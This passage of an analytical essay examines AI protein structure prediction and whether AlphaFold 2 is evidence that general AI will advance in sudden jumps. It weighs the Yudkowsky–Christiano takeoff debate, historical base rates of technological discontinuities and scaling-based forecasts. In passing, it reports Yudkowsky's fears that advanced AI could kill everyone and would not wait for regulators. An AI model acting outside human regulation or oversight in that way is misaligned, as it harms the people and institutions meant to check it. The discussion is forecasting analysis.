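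couteiral finds it hard to believe that data is the true bottleneck when companies have so much cash. But at the PDB's average of about $100,000 each, 500,000 structures would cost $50 billion, so not even Isomorphic Labs could simply buy them. OpenBind is feasible only because robots can soak one molecule after another into ready-made crystals, which should be far cheaper. The same shortcut could limit the variety of the proteins, since each new protein still needs its own crystals.

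More structures may not improve predictions of binding strength. In 2024 the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures for a second attempt, and their predictions got no better. Gilson and colleagues attribute this to the formulas used to estimate binding strength from a structure. For this task, OpenBind's measurements of binding strength may be more useful than its structures.

### OpenDDE's scaling plot

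Quanquan Gu, who led SeedFold's development at ByteDance, holds almost the opposite view. In a NetEase interview, *对话顾全全* (2026), he says that AI drug discovery has enough data and too little compute. SeedFold trained on 26.5 million structures, about twice as many as AlphaFold 3, while 1.3 billion are publicly available. Nearly all of those must be predictions, since the PDB is thousands of times smaller. A model can't learn much about how drugs bind from predicted structures of isolated proteins. Gu also has a commercial interest in this view, because he now runs a company founded on it.

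The main evidence for it is a plot by Hua and colleagues in which accuracy on antibodies rises smoothly with training compute. They conclude that the field is entering the "scaling regime" that transformed language models. The plot has the same basic weakness as the 2022 regression across five CASP systems, because every point is a different finished program. The six points are AlphaFold 3, SeedFold, ESMFold2, OpenDDE and two versions of Protenix. The plot omits Chai-1, Boltz-1 and OpenFold3, which appear in the paper's accuracy tests.

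The compute figures are rough too. Hua and colleagues estimate them like this:

training tokens = steps × GPUs × tokens per example

training cost = training tokens × parameters

Multiplying OpenDDE's 2.04 × 10¹⁰ tokens (residues or atoms) by its 655 million parameters gives 1.33 × 10¹⁹, but this isn't a count of operations. Training took 414,000 GPU-hours, which is between 2 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ operations at the utilisation rates of 5% and 40% used earlier for AlphaFold 2.

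The index is not off by the same factor for every program, so it distorts comparisons between them. OpenDDE's Pairformer is three times as wide as AlphaFold 3's. According to the paper, this triples its parameters and multiplies its computation by nine, but the index includes only the tripling. The index is also calculated as if the last stage of training ran on 400 GPUs, when it ran on 64. That alone appears to inflate OpenDDE's total by about 15%.

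The larger problem is that the programs differed in more than compute. OpenDDE's developers added a network stage that handles backbones and side chains separately, and they rewarded surfaces that fit together well. They also increased the share of training examples drawn from a special antibody collection, from none at the start of training to 13% at the end. Any of these changes could improve antibody predictions without extra compute. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that architecture, data quality and training strategy probably affect where each program falls.

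OpenDDE's developers made the comparison themselves, and their own program did best. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that OpenDDE, Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2 all beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests, and that many earlier claims of this kind had failed such checks. These results give some outside support for OpenDDE's accuracy, but they don't show why the programs are accurate.

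Compute may still have limited antibody prediction, in the sense that nobody had used enough of it. OpenDDE's GPU-hours would cost about $660,000 at the price couteiral assumes for AlphaFold 2. Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars could have paid for that years ago, so a lack of money didn't hold them back. They may have doubted that a larger model would help, or lacked the predicted complexes to train it on.

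### Generating more candidates

Extra compute at prediction time has clearer benefits, because researchers can vary it without changing the model. In 2022 the Wallner laboratory varied AlphaFold-Multimer's settings and ran it many times on each complex. *AFsample* reports that this raised the average DockQ from 0.41 to 0.55, with gains of more than 0.4 on eight targets. The laboratory won the category. According to *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server*, AlphaFold-Multimer with its standard settings came 31st.

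The gains were smaller once everyone had a large pool of candidate models. In 2024 a group called MassiveFold gave all entrants about 8,040 models for most complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that this helped some weaker groups but generally didn't bring predictions closer to the experimental structures. A large pool is useful only if a group can find the good model in it, and Zhang and colleagues report that even the group best at choosing picked its own best model for only about 60% of targets.

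OpenDDE has the same difficulty. This table shows how often its own choice was acceptable, and how often at least one of its candidates was:

| Antibody test set | OpenDDE's choice | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| PXMeter-AB | 51.0% | 65.9% |
| FoldBench-AB | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| 2026ARK-AB | 66.4% | 80.1% |

Always selecting the best candidate would add 12 to 15 points with no further training. Drawing more candidates adds less. On FoldBench-AB, the share of high-quality predictions among those OpenDDE selected rose from about 28% with one random starting point to about 34% with the largest number tried. If the largest number was a few hundred, each tenfold increase in compute added two or three points. The success rate for the best candidate rose much more, from 66% to above 90%, but that measure seems to use the looser standard of 0.23, and drawing more candidates can never make the best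 one worse. For antibodies, better ranking of candidates would therefore probably help more at present than ten times the inference compute.

Heavy sampling also distorts comparisons between programs. Gu points out that AlphaFold 3's usual result comes from 25 candidates per complex, while the results for some programs said to beat it come from 128 or 256.

### IsoDDE's undisclosed recipe

Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE in February 2026. According to couteiral, it roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the cases least like the training data. The company also reports better predictions of antibody interfaces, binding pockets and binding strength. Judging by these reported results, IsoDDE is the largest advance in predictions for drug molecules since AlphaFold 3.

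IsoDDE offers little evidence about the bottleneck, because Isomorphic Labs has released few details. couteiral infers from the company's hints that the design remains close to AlphaFold 3's. He suspects that much of the gain comes from private data and from the many computational chemists the company has hired, but he says outsiders can't tell. Hua and colleagues compared OpenDDE with IsoDDE, but they don't know IsoDDE's training data, its training method or how many candidates it draws, so they can't say which of these explains any difference.

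OpenDDE comes close to IsoDDE's reported accuracy on antibodies using public data, so private data probably isn't essential for that level of performance. The same reasoning doesn't extend to drugs, because Hua and colleagues don't claim to have optimised OpenDDE for drug molecules. In their early tests, accuracy at protein interfaces did little to predict accuracy at placing drugs. Drug companies also hold large private archives of the structures that the PDB lacks. Isomorphic Labs could largely settle whether private data matters by retraining IsoDDE on public structures alone and publishing the scores.

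## Whether AlphaFold is evidence that general AI will advance in jumps

AlphaFold 2 is weak evidence that general AI will arrive suddenly. It shows that a small, well-equipped team can far outperform an established field within two years. But the field had little money and shared its findings slowly, AlphaFold 2 was only a few years ahead of the recent trend, and people cite the case because progress jumped. The largest study of jumps in technology looked for trends likely to contain them, and found a large, clear jump in about a third.

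General AI, often called AGI, means a system that can do most of the mental work people do. The argument from proteins to general AI goes like this:

1. AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 was a discontinuity.
2. It came mainly from new ideas, not from more compute or data.
3. The development of general AI resembles protein structure prediction in the ways that made the jump possible.
4. Therefore, progress towards general AI will probably include a sudden jump.

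Even if the premises are true, a single example shows only that such jumps can happen, which is weak support for the claim that they probably will.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano said about AlphaFold

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued by online chat about how suddenly AI would transform the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had predicted in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On that view, AI will visibly transform the economy for years before it reaches its most extreme capabilities. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay roughly normal until the end.

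Christiano had asked in his essay for historical examples of "secret sauce", a missing insight that suddenly makes a technology powerful. Yudkowsky's list included AlphaFold 2, along with fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and the evolution of humans. He said AlphaFold 2 had shocked the field even though the first AlphaFold had already done so. He thought its parts had precedents across AI research, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also mocked the expectation that somebody else would have had a precursor 90% as good.

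By CASP's scores, he was right about the precursor. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 points on the hardest proteins, and 90 per cent of that is 78. Neither AlphaFold 1, which had scored 58, nor the runner-up in 2020, which scored about 61, reached that level.

Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and he guessed that its value was "pretty small". He said he would be surprised if research costing $X produced something worth far more than $X, though a return of ten times the cost wouldn't surprise him in a case somebody had picked because it worked well. He accepted that a new competitor could make a giant gain by improving faster than everyone else, but he bet that such competitors usually start out slightly worse than the existing leader. DeepMind is a counterexample, since it won by six points at its first attempt.

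By his own account, Yudkowsky had said as early as 2008 that he expected superintelligent AI to solve protein folding. That forecast was about what a far more powerful system could do, not how suddenly ordinary programs would improve. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't claim events had proved him right unless he said in advance what he expected. In comments on the published transcript, the two struggled to find something to bet on, partly because, as Yudkowsky put it, both would predict the near future by extending straight lines. If they expect much the same results in a field, those results can't do much to show whose theory is right.

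### A fast rise or a break in the trend

AlphaFold 2 was one to four years ahead of the pace of the previous few years, and about thirty years ahead of the average pace since 1994. Both figures compare it with a straight line, but progress can run far ahead of a straight line and still follow a smooth curve. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this with two cliffs that look the same from a distance. One is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top, while the other is a very steep slope.

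Sammy Martin applies the distinction to AI in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. He calls progress discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth. If one accelerating curve covers the whole period, progress is fast but continuous. The standard example of such a curve is hyperbolic growth:

y = C / (T − t)

Here y doubles whenever the time left until T halves. If T is 32 years away, the first doubling takes 16 years, the next takes 8 and the one after that takes 4. The curve has no break before T, but someone who expected every doubling to take 16 years would think there had been several.

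The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

CASP's scores on the hardest proteins also fit an accelerating curve. They rose by about 5 points a year from 2012 to 2016, 9 a year from 2016 to 2018, and 14.5 a year from 2018 to 2020, so the rate grew by a factor of 1.8 and then 1.6. A forecaster in 2018 who expected it to grow by a factor of 1.8 again would have predicted a score of about 90 in 2020, which is slightly too high. But nobody had a good reason to choose that curve in 2018, because it rests on only two earlier rates. The 2020 result is compatible with a fast,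 continuous rise, but the fit doesn't show that the rise was continuous.

Yudkowsky thinks people make too much of this distinction, since some part of any process is continuous and the world can still change abruptly. One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission causes k further fissions on average. After n generations, the reaction has grown by a factor of kⁿ. Over 10,000 generations:

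0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

A 0.2% change in k, the neutron multiplication factor, separates a nuclear chain reaction that dies out from one that runs away. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes good enough at improving AI. Martin replies that AI able to speed up research slightly should come before AI able to speed it up enormously, so self-improvement could produce very fast growth without a sudden jump.

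The history of protein structure prediction has almost no bearing on AI self-improvement, which is one of the main reasons people expect general AI to advance suddenly. AlphaFold 2 didn't design its successor. One version of the network did produce training examples for the next, but engineers made the improvements.

### One missing idea or many small ones

There is fairly good evidence that a lack of ideas limited the field between 2018 and 2020, even though DeepMind probably needed a lot of compute to find the missing ideas. But many people who expect a jump in general AI expect it to come from a single insight. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this the "one algorithm" argument. It holds that if intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find the key to it in one step or a few, and each step would bring huge progress.

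AI Impacts finds it a weak argument that general AI will advance in a jump because intelligence may be simple to invent. People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. It would be persuaded by strong reasons to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention, together with evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. AlphaFold 2 is evidence of neither, because it combined many new parts, most of which apparently added only a few points each.

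Martin explains that technologies with many parts usually improve smoothly because people can get fairly good results while some parts are still missing. Likewise, without one idea worth 2.5 points, AlphaFold 2 would have scored about 84.5 and still beaten the runner-up by more than 23 points. This supports Christiano's general claim that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually possible and easier to build. DeepMind presumably built such versions privately, and outsiders saw only the one it entered in 2020.

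The jump in the public record therefore came partly from one team gathering many improvements before showing any of them. Christiano's view allows for this. He told Yudkowsky that he expects the usefulness of AI systems to rise smoothly, while the size of the visible steps depends on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. Yudkowsky's description of AlphaFold 2 also fits, because he credits DeepMind's unique ability to combine many pieces. On either account, AlphaFold is a precedent for one laboratory pulling far ahead of the others, but much weaker evidence that a single undiscovered principle will suddenly produce general AI.

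### Jumps in neglected fields

The most important objection to comparing AlphaFold with general AI is that jumps happen in fields with few resources. Martin says a jump usually comes from either a physical threshold, such as the critical mass of a nuclear weapon, or low effort, which lets a few people make several breakthroughs before anyone else makes one. He thinks low effort explains most of the Wright brothers' success. Guns, by contrast, were worse than crossbows at first and improved over centuries as many people worked on them.

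Christiano adds that in a neglected field, many easy improvements remain, so a rich newcomer can make several in quick succession. He thinks something like this happened in Go when a large laboratory, rather than individual programmers, began making the best programs, though he puts the jump at only a few years. As a technology becomes valuable, it attracts people and money, the easy improvements run out, and nobody can get far ahead. General AI would be worth trillions of dollars, so he expects companies to be competing hard already, and selling slightly worse versions, before anyone builds the most powerful one.

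The Wright brothers are an apparent counterexample, since flight became very valuable. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano argued that their aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on it. Flight became more like an industry as the machines improved. On this view, many people are normally working on a technology before it has large effects.

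In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi counts dozens of academic groups working on protein structure prediction, probably with researchers in the low hundreds, against about ten people at DeepMind. The academics had decades of experience and, taken together, a fair amount of computing power. AlQuraishi contrasts the field with Go, which only a handful of people had worked on. If the number of researchers is what matters, AlphaFold is some evidence against Christiano's view.

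AlphaFold is a much less awkward case if money matters more. AlQuraishi says that drug companies spent almost nothing on methods for predicting structures, although some owned private collections that rivalled or exceeded the PDB for certain protein families. University laboratories almost never employed well-paid software engineers. If the field had 200 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $40 million, or 0.4% of the roughly $10 billion that Christiano guessed the world was spending each year on AI research in 2021.

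AlQuraishi makes a comparison that helps Christiano's case, though he means it as an attack on the drug industry. He asks readers to imagine that no technology company had invested in image recognition and a drug company then entered the main contest and beat everyone. He calls this absurd, because technology companies pay for research on the problems that matter to them. If he is right, an outsider could win so easily at predicting protein structures only because the companies with the most to gain had stayed away.

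The academic groups also worked largely in isolation, keeping their discoveries to themselves until after each CASP. They therefore learned from one another's work about once every two years, while machine-learning researchers typically shared theirs every few months. That is why Xu's and Zhang's groups, whose methods might together have rivalled AlphaFold 1, didn't combine them in time. AlQuraishi blames an academic culture in which each small group defends its territory, and the prestige of CASP, which set the two-year schedule. DeepMind's ten people could presumably share their findings with one another at any time.

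This is a reasonable explanation of the 2018 result but a weaker one of the 2020 result. By 2020 everyone knew that a rich competitor had arrived and roughly how its first system worked, yet DeepMind's lead grew from 6 points to 26. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi describes the 2018 result as faster than normal but within the usual bounds of academic progress, and the 2020 result as very different.

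Two years may have been too short for universities to win grants and hire engineers, or for drug companies to start research groups. If so, competition prevents jumps only after it has had several years to build up. Christiano concedes something similar about AI, saying his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

### How to draw the boundary of a field

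Yudkowsky answers that big fields contain many neglected areas, and that important inventions often come from them. Many people worked on transport, but few were building anything like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He points out that when DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of 15 with a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system. He argues that general AI could likewise come from a strange prototype outside the main work of a trillion-dollar industry.

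This is a serious difficulty for Christiano, because almost any field looks uncrowded if its boundary is narrow enough. Protein structure prediction shows how much depends on the choice:

| Boundary | Who was inside it in 2018 | How crowded it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Drug research | Companies with hundreds of thousands of employees | Very |
| Protein structure prediction | Dozens of groups, low hundreds of researchers | Fairly |
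| Structure prediction by a full-time industrial machine-learning team | About ten people at DeepMind | Hardly at all |

Someone defending Christiano could choose the bottom row after every jump, and then no evidence could count against his theory. Christiano does resist boundaries that are too wide. In the discussion by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he says that general investment in better software gives no reason to expect slow progress at Go. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how narrow a boundary should be.

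A fairer rule is to define the field by the result people want, before anyone knows who will succeed. The field then includes everyone trying to predict protein structures, whatever their method or employer. By this rule, AlphaFold 2 came from a field with a moderate number of people and little money. General AI has far more of both, so AlphaFold 2 doesn't refute Christiano, but it shows that a few hundred experts aren't enough to prevent a jump.

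AI Impacts also said in advance that it would consider jumps around general AI more likely if recent AI progress had included at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, on a measure that people had already worked to improve. It said this when discussing AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games. Some people had called AlphaZero a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, but AI Impacts wasn't sure that anyone had previously put effort into that ability. AlphaFold 2 easily meets the condition about effort, since researchers had been competing at CASP since 1994. It meets the condition about size only if its baseline includes the slow years before 2016.

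### One skill and general ability

General AI also has no single score, whereas everyone working on protein structure prediction could aim at one public number from CASP. When Christiano suggested measuring the yearly rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" If general ability were the average of 100 equally weighted skills, each scored out of 100, a 29-point gain in one skill would raise the average by only 0.29 points.

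Yudkowsky would reply that one underlying ability can raise many skills at once. His example is the human brain, which evolution shaped for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and which people later used to design nuclear power stations. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain, whereas AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful.

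AlphaFold 2 doesn't help settle whether general AI will advance in jumps. After retraining, its design also worked for complexes of several proteins, but it didn't make DeepMind's systems better at mathematics or conversation. Evidence that one discovery can improve everything at once would have to come from a broader system.

### Scores and economic effects

A jump in a score need not produce a jump in anything people would pay for. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts them about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but finds no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Germany's First World War Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile, but the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

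Grace found that jumps are more common in "features", meaning desirable qualities that aren't the main point of the work. Sixteen features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. GDT_TS could belong in either group. It measures the main result for someone trying to predict structures, but for a drug company, an accurate backbone is one useful feature of a project that also requires chemistry and years of clinical trials.

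Christiano's test of value against cost is hard to apply because DeepMind hasn't said what AlphaFold 2 cost. If it spent $50 million, mostly on salaries, then the value that Christiano said wouldn't surprise him, ten times the cost, would be $500 million. That would pay for about 5,000 experimental structures at $100,000 each, which is roughly what the PDB gains in five months. It seems quite possible that AlphaFold 2 has saved experimenters more work than that, so Christiano's guess that its value was small may have been wrong.

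AlphaFold 2's effect on experiments isn't obvious from the Protein Data Bank, which has kept growing at much the same rate even though Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures. Experimenters may have moved on to harder structures, or they may use predictions to finish their own work sooner.

Yudkowsky isn't troubled by the gap between AlphaFold's scores and its economic effect. He said that neither version of AlphaFold had much affected the real world, and he used vaccines to explain why. Designing one already took about a day, and regulators took up most of the remaining time. He thinks a dangerous AI would not wait for regulators. So AlphaFold 2 doesn't support the idea that the economy will jump, but it also doesn't count against his main fear, that an AI's abilities could jump while the economy looks normal.

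### The problem AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 avoided the problem that sceptics had called hard. It relies on alignments of related proteins, and it usually does poorly on a natural protein with no known relatives. After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi thought something like a solution to the usual CASP problem was conceivable within about five years. But methods that use coevolution describe a whole family of proteins, and tell us much less about a mutated or newly designed one. He saw no real progress on predicting the structures of such proteins from their own sequences, and thought a solution to that problem could be 20 years away.

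AlphaFold 2's use of alignments doesn't make its jump at CASP any smaller, since the contest had always allowed them and the strongest rival systems used them too. But it does limit what else the case can prove. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people are too quick to assume AI will get through hard problems slowly. DeepMind solved an easier version of a hard problem, because the evolutionary record already contained many of the clues.

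The easier version was still the one that most biologists with an ordinary protein needed. An AI developer might likewise find a way around a problem that experts think will take decades, and the experts' estimate would then give little warning.

### Choosing examples because they jumped

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander calls this kind of debate "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's analogy with one of its own. Yudkowsky and Christiano each cite examples that favour their own view. Yudkowsky's include AlphaFold, nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, while Christiano's include chess programs, ships and the Industrial Revolution.

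A calculation with invented numbers shows how much selection weakens an example as evidence. Suppose AI researchers track 30 separate measures, and that over some period each has a 3% chance of a jump like AlphaFold 2's in a "smooth" world and a 10% chance in a "jumpy" one.

| What the observer learns | Chance in the smooth world | Chance in the jumpy world | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure, picked in advance, jumped | 3% | 10% | Jumpy, 3.3 to 1 |
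| At least one of the 30 jumped | 60% | 96% | Jumpy, 1.6 to 1 |
| Exactly one jumped and 29 didn't | 37% | 14% | Smooth, 2.6 to 1 |

The same jump can be good evidence that progress tends to come in jumps, weak evidence for that, or evidence against it, depending on how the observer found it and what happened elsewhere. The top row doesn't apply here, because Yudkowsky named protein folding in 2008 as a problem for superintelligent AI, not as a measure on which to look for earlier jumps. The real numbers for the bottom row are unknown, but AI Impacts has checked two other AI measures. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Image-labelling accuracy also had no such jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the main contest, although that trend had only two earlier years of data.

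### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology to get beyond individual examples. As before, a discontinuity is a jump of at least ten years' progress, a large one is at least a hundred, and a robust one clearly breaks an established trend.

| | All discontinuities | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |
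| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The ten events behind the large, robust jumps were the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

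These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says its cases lean heavily towards large discontinuities because its researchers were looking for them. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking a more random set of 50 technologies, and judged that 12 (24%) had plausibly had a big discontinuity. A researcher replied to the post that AI Impacts had measured seven of these 12 and confirmed only three. If the same share of all 12 held up, the rate would fall to about 10%.

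Even the 10% figure is the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's whole history, while forecasters of general AI usually care about a jump at one particular stage, around the time AI matches people. Grace's average is 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance in any given decade. That figure may be too low for a period of unusually rapid change. She found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Protein structure prediction sped up sharply in 2016, so going by her pattern, a jump was more likely there than in most other areas.

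AI Impacts has found no persuasive argument that general AI is an exception to the low base rate, though it regards the question as open. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* says that a 2025 reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, also saw no good arguments for "highly discontinuous progress". Christiano is less confident than his side of the debate might suggest. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, but Christiano defines a fast takeoff by how quickly world output doubles, so one could happen without a break in any trend.

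Adding AlphaFold 2 to AI Impacts' collection would barely change the share of trends with a discontinuity, which is 53% (20 of 38) without it. The share would rise to 54% (21 of 39) if AlphaFold 2 were measured against the average pace since 1994, but fall to 51% if it were measured against the pace just before 2020, because it then wouldn't count as a discontinuity.

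## How scaling-based forecasts fare against the protein record

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate computing power and add an allowance for better algorithms. For proteins, this method would have missed both the flat decade and AlphaFold 2. It also gives no stable estimate of how much extra compute AlphaFold 2's ideas were equivalent to, which could be a factor of a few thousand or a factor with 87 digits. Language models suit the method better, because their error falls predictably and forecasters usually track an average over many skills. A forecaster can add a chance of a jump to the trend, but the protein record gives only a very rough idea of how large that chance should be.

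### From scaling laws to dates

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's error falls as its developers make it larger or train it on more data. Researchers call this error the loss. For a language model, it measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual form:

L = ε + ζ / pᵃ + η / dᵇ

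Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and d is the amount of training data. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to their results, and ε is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Training takes about 6 × p × d operations, so developers with a fixed budget must choose between a larger network and more data.

If developers divide their compute well between model size and training data, the loss above its irreducible minimum is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute. Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving this excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. That is about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1, and about a million times as much if α is 0.05.

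Forecasters account for better algorithms by multiplying physical compute by an efficiency factor, and they call the result effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate, based on hundreds of language models, that algorithms became more than 10,000 times as efficient in ten years while physical compute grew ten-million-fold. Algorithmic efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 a year and physical compute by about 5, so effective compute grew more than twelvefold each year.

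Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to turn such trends into dates. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimates how much compute it would take to train:

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of its own experience. Cotra puts it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × Pᵅ is the number of examples needed to train a network of that size. H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds the AI must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

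The median estimates for the versions based on neural networks range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, mostly because the horizon, H, varies. Cotra considers anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and a year has about 30 million seconds. A later step estimates when somebody could afford that much compute.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, from January 2023, adds a feedback loop in which effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of AI research. Davidson estimates that AI that could do all human jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He thinks the most likely figure is around 10,000 times. In his central scenario, AI crosses this gap in about three years.

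Between them, these models depend on four assumptions: that performance rises smoothly with effective compute, that algorithmic efficiency grows steadily, that training data keeps pace, and that research labour and compute can at least partly replace each other.

### Smooth progress with one method

Scores in protein structure prediction rose smoothly with compute as long as the method stayed the same. The Rosetta runs fit a straight line well, with a slope of only 0.3 GDT_TS points per tenfold increase in compute on the hardest targets. A forecaster who extended that line would have predicted almost no progress, and would have been roughly right until other methods took over.

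Zhao and Ren warn that an exponent describes one family of models over the measured range. A change in the training method or the data can alter both the slope and the floor. This seriously limits forecasts of protein scores, because nearly all the progress after 2012 came from such changes.

Part of the roughness could come from the score. Language-model researchers fit scaling laws to loss, which responds to every small improvement, while GDT_TS counts residues inside fixed distance cutoffs. If every residue in a prediction were 2.1 Å out of place, it would score 50. Cutting each error to 1.9 Å would raise the score to 75. Real predictions contain a mixture of errors, which weakens this effect. On some proteins AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next-best method about 20. No small change in error could produce a gap that large, so the cutoffs did not create the jump, though they may have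 made it sharper.

### The compute equivalent of AlphaFold 2's lead

AlphaFold 2 beat the runner-up by 26 points on the hardest targets in 2020. To express that lead as compute, a forecaster asks how much more compute the older methods would have needed to close the gap:

factor = 10^(lead ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

Thompson and colleagues fitted a slope of 6.69 points per tenfold increase in compute across five CASP systems. At that rate, the 26-point lead equals 3.89 tenfold increases (26 / 6.69), or about 7,700 times as much compute. Other slopes from the same paper give very different estimates.

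| Slope | Points per tenfold compute | Compute equivalent of 26 points |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between the five systems | 7.5 | 3,000 times |
| The five systems | 6.7 | 7,700 times |
| Rosetta, hardest targets, figure in the text | 3 | 460 million times |
| Rosetta, hardest targets, figure in the results table | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁸⁶ times |

The bottom figure is more compute than anyone could use (the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms), so the old search program would never have caught up. Even the factor of 7,700 is very uncertain, ranging from about 200 to about ten trillion across the 95% confidence interval for the slope used to calculate it.

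Neither slope fits the question well. The slope across the five systems already includes the benefit of better ideas, so using it to estimate how much compute AlphaFold 2's ideas were worth probably gives too low a figure. The Rosetta slope comes from an older kind of program, whereas the runner-up in 2020 relied on neural networks. Nobody has published a slope for the runner-up's system. If that system would have levelled off at, say, 70 points, no amount of compute would have taken it to 87, so the factor wouldn't exist.

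An idea therefore has a compute equivalent only relative to a particular older method and level of performance. The conversion works well if the older method would eventually reach that level, but fails if the idea makes possible something the older method couldn't do with any amount of compute.

The conversion also makes the first assumption hard to test. After any jump, a forecaster can choose an efficiency factor large enough to put the new result back on a smooth curve. With a factor of 7,700, AlphaFold 2 sits exactly on Thompson and colleagues' line. But the curve is useful for forecasting only if somebody can predict the factor beforehand, which nobody could do in 2018.

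### Steady gains in efficiency

The second assumption does worse than the first. Suppose Thompson and colleagues' slope held throughout CASP's history. The growth in effective compute that it implies for each two-year round is then:

| Period | Points gained per round | Implied growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Flat decade (assumed rate) | 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 2012–2016 | 10 | 31 times |
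| 2016–2018 | 18 | 490 times |
| 2018–2020 | 29 | 22,000 times |

The top row makes no sense because it implies that algorithms became five times less efficient every two years. It has effective compute growing only 1.2 times per round, while Thompson and colleagues' central estimate is that physical compute grew by 145% a year, or sixfold per round, though this trend is very uncertain. It is much more likely that extra compute helped the methods of that decade far less than the slope suggests.

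In the bottom row, AlphaFold 2's larger training run accounts for a factor of about 30 out of the 22,000. The remaining factor of roughly 700 would be two years of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress in language models, at 2.5 times a year, gave about a sixfold gain in two years. A forecaster who measured algorithmic progress on proteins in 2010 and assumed it would stay steady would have been far too pessimistic about 2020. One who extended the 2018–2020 rate would have expected impossible scores by 2022.

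### Data that didn't keep pace

Larger networks usually need more training data, but researchers have disagreed about how much more. As Lourie and colleagues recount, an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and others concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that both should grow at the same rate, so developers had trained the early language models on too little text. Under the 2022 rule, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

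The Protein Data Bank could not have supplied that much data. It held about 140,000 structures in 2018 and gains around 12,000 a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 105 years. AlphaFold 2 used about 30 times as much training compute as AlphaFold 1. By the same rule, it would have needed 5.5 times as much data, but its set of experimental structures was only slightly larger than AlphaFold 1's. DeepMind made up much of the difference with about 350,000 predicted structures, although the new design reached most of its accuracy without them.

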